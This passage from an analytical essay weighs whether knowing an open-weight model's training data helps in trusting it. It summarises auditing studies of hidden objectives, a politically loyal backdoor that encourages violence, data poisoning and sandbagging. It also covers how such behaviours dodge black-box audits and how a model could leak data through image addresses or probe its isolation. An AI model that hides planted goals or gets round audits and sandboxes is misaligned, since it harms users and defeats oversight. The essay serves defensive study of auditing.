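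Their own tool doesn't have this problem. It consists of two copies of the model being examined. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the model was computing. An agent with this tool could ask the model for an omelette recipe, see chocolate in it, and read a description of the model's activations that mentioned known biases of reward models. Agents won this way without any access to the training data, and the tool's own training didn't include the incriminating documents.

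The descriptions can contain false details, and the tool didn't reveal the objective when the researchers applied it to a later layer. The researchers also changed the grading rules because the earlier ones gave too little credit for evidence from activations. Still, this is the best evidence so far that someone with a model's weights sometimes doesn't need its training data. The researchers released their training code and ready-made versions for popular open models, so anyone can try the tool.

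In the same experiment, agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the data. The agents with full access mostly searched the later fine-tuning data, where they expected to find the cause. Those limited to the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. An examiner with more data can therefore do worse if the extra data leads them to look in the wrong place.

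Both approaches probably worked better in the game than they would on a real saboteur's model. The training data in the game contained documents that explained the hidden objective in plain English, which someone planting a backdoor would have no reason to include. Such documents greatly help someone searching the data, and probably also help a tool that puts activations into words.

### Secret loyalties, and screening the data

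Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested models closer to what a saboteur might build. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 to favour a particular politician. When a user in a test conversation expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician, about 70 percent of the time the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. In other conversations, the models behaved normally.

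Five standard black-box methods, including direct questions and starting the model's answer for it, never detected the behaviour, even when the examiner knew what kind of conversation would activate it. Only examiners who knew which politician to ask about had any success, and their best method worked 17 percent of the time. Trying every plausible politician under every plausible condition would take 200,000 conversations, assuming 100 of each and 20 conversations per combination.

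Looking at the data was much more productive. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones, sampled 100 at random, and had another model rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25 percent, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125 percent, one of three. An examiner who saw one of the poisoned conversations would know roughly what to look for in the model.

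In each sample, two harmless conversations also got the top rating. Such false positives matter little when one conversation in 32 is poisoned, but they would matter a great deal if poison were rare. Suppose a million examples include 250 poisoned ones, and the rating model catches 40 percent of these, about the same share as here. It would flag 100 poisoned examples and some 20,000 harmless ones. The poison was also easy to recognise because it openly encouraged violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that data designed to look innocent, as in subliminal learning, could evade this screening entirely.

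They did not test white-box methods, so their results don't show that an examiner with the weights needs the data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did test such methods, on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, using an AI agent that had no access to the training data. The agent knew each model had a planted behaviour and was allowed ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second model write many different openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read activations did worse than this, some of them worse than chat alone.

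The tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents that described their behaviour, as in the auditing game. It helped much less on models trained on examples of the behaviour, which is how most of the backdoors in public demonstrations were made. It hardly helped at all if those models had also been given the stronger of two kinds of training to conceal the behaviour.

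### What the data is worth to an examiner

Data mainly helps examiners decide what to test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for access to data and documentation in general. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that reads a customer's fine-tuning dataset, works out what attack it might contain, and tests the resulting model for it. The agent did better than other detectors and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless fine-tuning jobs, but it missed half of the harmful ones even though it had all the fine-tuning data and the original model.

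Knowing the training data is rarely enough by itself to justify trusting a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the training settings. Knowing the data may not be necessary either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly fine-tuning a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviour without the trigger or the original data. So far this has worked only in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with other auditing methods.

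All of this evidence comes from models that researchers sabotaged themselves, and usually from only a few of them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform, acknowledges that ten models and one team of examiners are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The experiments support the claim that data gives an examiner a substantial advantage, especially a small fine-tuning dataset with recognisable poison in it, but not the claim that an examiner without data is helpless.

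### The publisher's record and legal liability

Most people who rely on a model have never examined it. They trust its publisher, assuming that an established company wouldn't risk its business by planting a backdoor. This is part of what "trusted source" means, so it can replace knowing the training data but not knowing where the model came from.

The assumption that a publisher wouldn't sabotage its own model is reasonable when exposure is likely and expensive. If a publisher would lose L from being caught, and the chance of being caught is p, sabotage makes financial sense only if it brings in more than p × L. A company with $10 billion to lose and a 1 percent chance of exposure would need to gain more than $100 million. Publishing the weights makes exposure more likely, because anyone can keep a copy that the publisher can't withdraw and examine it years later with better tools.

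This reasoning works best for widely used models and conspicuous behaviour. A backdoor that activates only for one victim is much less likely to be discovered, and a planted security flaw can pass for an ordinary mistake. The risk of exposure also doesn't deter a government that orders a company to cooperate and doesn't care what happens to the company afterwards. A stranger who uploads an altered model under a new name has almost nothing to lose. A publisher's good record also doesn't protect users from poisoning that the publisher failed to notice.

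How a publisher reacts to reported problems is part of its record. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A publisher of open weights can only warn users and release a better version. Some publishers may not reply to reports at all. The security company Mindgard told CBS News that it had told Moonshot AI about a way around the safeguards of one of its Kimi models and had received no reply.

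Legal liability should in theory give a publisher more reason to be careful, and it can also cover negligence, such as failing to filter training data. In practice, a user would struggle to recover a loss. Licences for open-weight models commonly disclaim any warranty, and the user would have to prove that the weights caused the loss and identify who was responsible for the part at fault. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several jurisdictions, which makes this harder. A company that needs legal recourse can instead buy a supported version from a vendor that accepts liability by contract. The vendor then has a reason to check the model, though backdoors are as hard for it to find as for anyone else.

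### Limiting what the model can reach

A user can also limit the harm a malicious model could do. A model with no network connection can't upload files, and one that can only read a single folder can't delete another. These limits work the same way whatever is in the weights, so the user doesn't have to find a backdoor or know who trained the model.

The limits have to cover everything the model's output can affect. For example, some chat programs automatically load an image when an answer contains its web address. A model could put private text into such an address, and the chat program would send that text to the server when it fetched the image, even if the weights were on an isolated machine. A capable agent may also look for weaknesses in the isolation itself, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests.

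Help Net Security quotes ProjectDiscovery's warning about its own backdoored coding model: "almost nothing you run today would notice." Limits on access can still work when a backdoor goes unnoticed. Restricting the machine's connections to a short list of approved addresses would have kept the model from downloading its credential-stealing program, and keeping credentials off the machine would have left the program none to steal.

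These limits reduce how much the user needs to trust the model, but they don't give the user a reason to trust it. The same is true of having a person review everything the model produces, since that is checking rather than trusting. A defender of the fifth premise could therefore say that both measures leave the premise intact, because the premise concerns what justifies relying on the output. But the original argument was about whether running a model locally helps, and doing so can clearly help someone who has made trust mostly unnecessary.

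Limits on a model's access can't stop harm carried by the output it is allowed to produce. If a user puts the model's code into a product, any flaw planted in the code ships with it. Similarly, a false sentence in a report is just as dangerous when the model that wrote it had no network access.

### Testing on the user's own work

Tests on a user's own work give a reason to rely on the model's output, because they help estimate how often it fails on the kind of input it will receive. If someone picks n of these inputs at random and finds no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For example, if 300 randomly chosen documents produce no serious errors, the rate of serious errors is probably below 1 percent.

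This covers some backdoors as well as ordinary mistakes. A trigger that often occurs in the user's work will probably turn up in the tests, even if the tester doesn't know what it is, and one that never occurs there does no harm.

The reasoning fails when future inputs differ from the tested ones. An outsider may be able to supply the trigger, perhaps by putting it on a web page the model reads. A trigger can also be a date that hasn't arrived or the name of a project that hasn't started. Users can partly address this by continuing to check a random sample of outputs after they start relying on the model.

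The tester also has to be able to recognise a failure. Checking the date in a summary is easy, but checking a program for security flaws is much harder. A failure rate below 1 percent may be fine for meeting notes but unacceptable where a single failure could expose every customer's records.

### Comparing models from different developers

Users who can't recognise a wrong answer themselves can ask a second model and look for disagreements. If each model gets 1 percent of questions wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one question in 10,000. The user would then check the questions on which the models disagree, about 2 percent of the total.

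Different language models' errors are unlikely to be independent. Developers collect much of the same web text, so one set of poisoned pages could affect all their models. They also fine-tune each other's models and train on each other's outputs. Shared text alone was enough to make the separately trained Pythia twins look related. If just a tenth of each model's errors came from a shared cause, both models would be wrong on about 11 questions in 10,000, instead of the one expected if their errors were independent.

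A lineage test can help users avoid comparing two descendants of the same model. To avoid comparing models that share training data, users need to know what each was trained on, so disclosure is useful even if nobody reads the training documents. A list of sources and of the models that generated synthetic text would be enough to rule out some poor choices.

The method also works better for factual questions than for code, because two factual answers are easy to compare but two good programs can look completely different. Running both programs on the same inputs would reveal ordinary bugs, but might not reveal a planted flaw, which an attacker would design to have no effect in normal use. Having the second model review the first one's code makes more sense. The attack would then succeed only if the reviewer missed the flaw, and an attacker who controlled only the first model couldn't count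 on that.

### Country of origin

Governments often have to decide about many models at once, and several have used the developer's country as a shortcut. In February 2025, for example, Australia ordered federal departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices.

Some of these rules address data exposure rather than the backdoors this argument is about. An app that sends prompts to a server in China puts the user's data within reach of the Chinese authorities, but running the same developer's weights on an isolated machine does not. Only a rule about the weights therefore needs a claim about backdoors to justify it.

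There is a serious case for such a rule. A government can pressure developers in its own country, and China already requires its developers' models to follow its political line. A foreign customer would find it hard to sue those developers or inspect their records. Since no scanner can show that a model is clean, any estimate of the chance that somebody tampered with it has to depend partly on who had the motive and the opportunity. As a hypothetical example, if 1 percent of models from a hostile country contained a backdoor, compared with 0.1 percent of models from elsewhere, a defence ministry would be right to care about the tenfold difference.

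On the same figures, 99 percent of the hostile country's models would be clean, and some models from elsewhere wouldn't be. A model's origin therefore can't settle whether someone tampered with it. A Chinese model had the lowest vulnerability score of the five that Booz Allen tested. An outsider can poison web pages that an American company later trains on, and an employee can sabotage a model in any country. Help Net Security quotes F5 Labs on open-weight models from the United States, France and Abu Dhabi as well as China: "None of them are without security limitations."

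A model's country of origin is also often unclear. An American company can fine-tune a Chinese model and publish it under an American name. A ban based on names would miss that model, but would catch the descendant of Mistral's model that has DeepSeek and Qwen in its name. A ban based on lineage would rely on tests that don't work for every model, and a ban on any Chinese influence would have to cover synthetic text whose source nobody recorded.

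Bans also have drawbacks. According to CBS News, researchers say China's open-weight models are catching up with American ones, and open-weight models tend to be cheaper than closed ones. Excluding Chinese models also leaves fewer independent models to compare, and those that remain are more likely to share the same blind spots. Origin is a reasonable ground for examining a model more closely or giving it less access, but it is a poor substitute for doing either.

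### Someone summarising private notes offline

Someone might download an open-weight model to summarise a diary and some medical notes on a laptop with the network switched off. Their main concern is privacy, and for that the training data doesn't matter. Even a model designed to steal the notes couldn't send them anywhere, provided the laptop doesn't pass on the output when it reconnects.

The summaries could still be wrong, but this user wrote the notes, can compare a few dozen summaries with them, and will probably notice if something important is missing. Hardly anyone else can put a trigger into the notes unless the user pastes in emails or web pages. A model with political restrictions might handle some subjects badly, and the user can find that out by testing it on those subjects.

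The source matters slightly more than the data, because a malicious download could attack the laptop before the model produces any output. Using a weight file in a format that can't run code, and loading it with a well-known program, removes most of this risk. The argument's conclusion is false for this person, because running the model locally helps a great deal even if they have never heard of the publisher and know nothing about the training data.

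### A company running a coding agent with credentials

A company's coding agent is much riskier. It reads web pages, bug reports and other people's code, any of which could contain a trigger. It can run commands and may have credentials for the company's servers. The code it writes also ends up in products, where a planted flaw could go unnoticed for years.

The company should first reduce the agent's access. The agent can work on a separate machine, connect only to approved addresses, and use credentials that expire within an hour and cover one project. This limits what the model could steal, whatever it was trained on. The company then has to review the agent's code as if it came from an unknown contractor, which it would need to do anyway because models write a lot of insecure code even when nobody has sabotaged them.

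Knowing the pretraining data would add little. Nobody at the company could find a few hundred poisoned code samples among trillions of tokens, and a finding of "no known malware" would not cover most of the company's concerns. The fine-tuning data is more useful, especially if the company wants a version adapted by a third party. A set of a few thousand examples is small enough to screen, and an auditor could rerun the training to confirm that no other data was used. If the third party won't provide the examples, the company can fine-tune the original developer's signed release instead.

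The training data matters here, but less than the agent's permissions and where the file came from. A company that knew nothing about the data but gave the agent no access to its servers would be better off than one that had read every training document and gave the agent permanent access.

### A ministry using a model for analysis

Suppose a foreign ministry uses a model to read thousands of reports and advise on how other governments are likely to behave. Running the model on an isolated network protects the ministry's secrets, but the ministry should worry most about skewed analysis. A model that consistently made one country's intentions look slightly more peaceful could influence policy without sending any data outside the network.

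Most of the alternatives are weak in this case. Officials often can't tell whether an assessment was right until years later, if at all, so tests on the ministry's own work would miss a slant. A hostile government may have the resources to build a model with a secret loyalty, and would accept a loss of reputation that would deter a company. Examiners with only black-box access failed to find such a loyalty unless they knew whom the model favoured.

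A ministry at least knows which countries to suspect. It can write invented reports of a border incident, swap the countries' names and see whether the model's assessment changes. With 400 pairs of reports, chance alone would rarely make the model favor one country in more than 55 percent of them. A difference might reflect real history rather than sabotage, so the ministry should run the same test on models from other developers and look for one that stands out. A model could still pass this test and show its slant only under a condition the ministry didn't test.

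The training data matters most to this user. It would show which countries' newspapers and official statements shaped the model, and which political answers the developer rewarded during fine-tuning. A political slant needn't be hidden or even intentional, so someone reading the data is more likely to recognise its source than to spot a secret trigger. A large government customer may also be able to insist on seeing data that the developer won't publish.

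The original argument, then, is close to right about what the ministry should ask for, though even full answers wouldn't rule out a trait passed on through text that looks harmless. The ministry could still use a model it knows little about to sort documents or find relevant passages, as long as an analyst reads the originals and writes the assessment.
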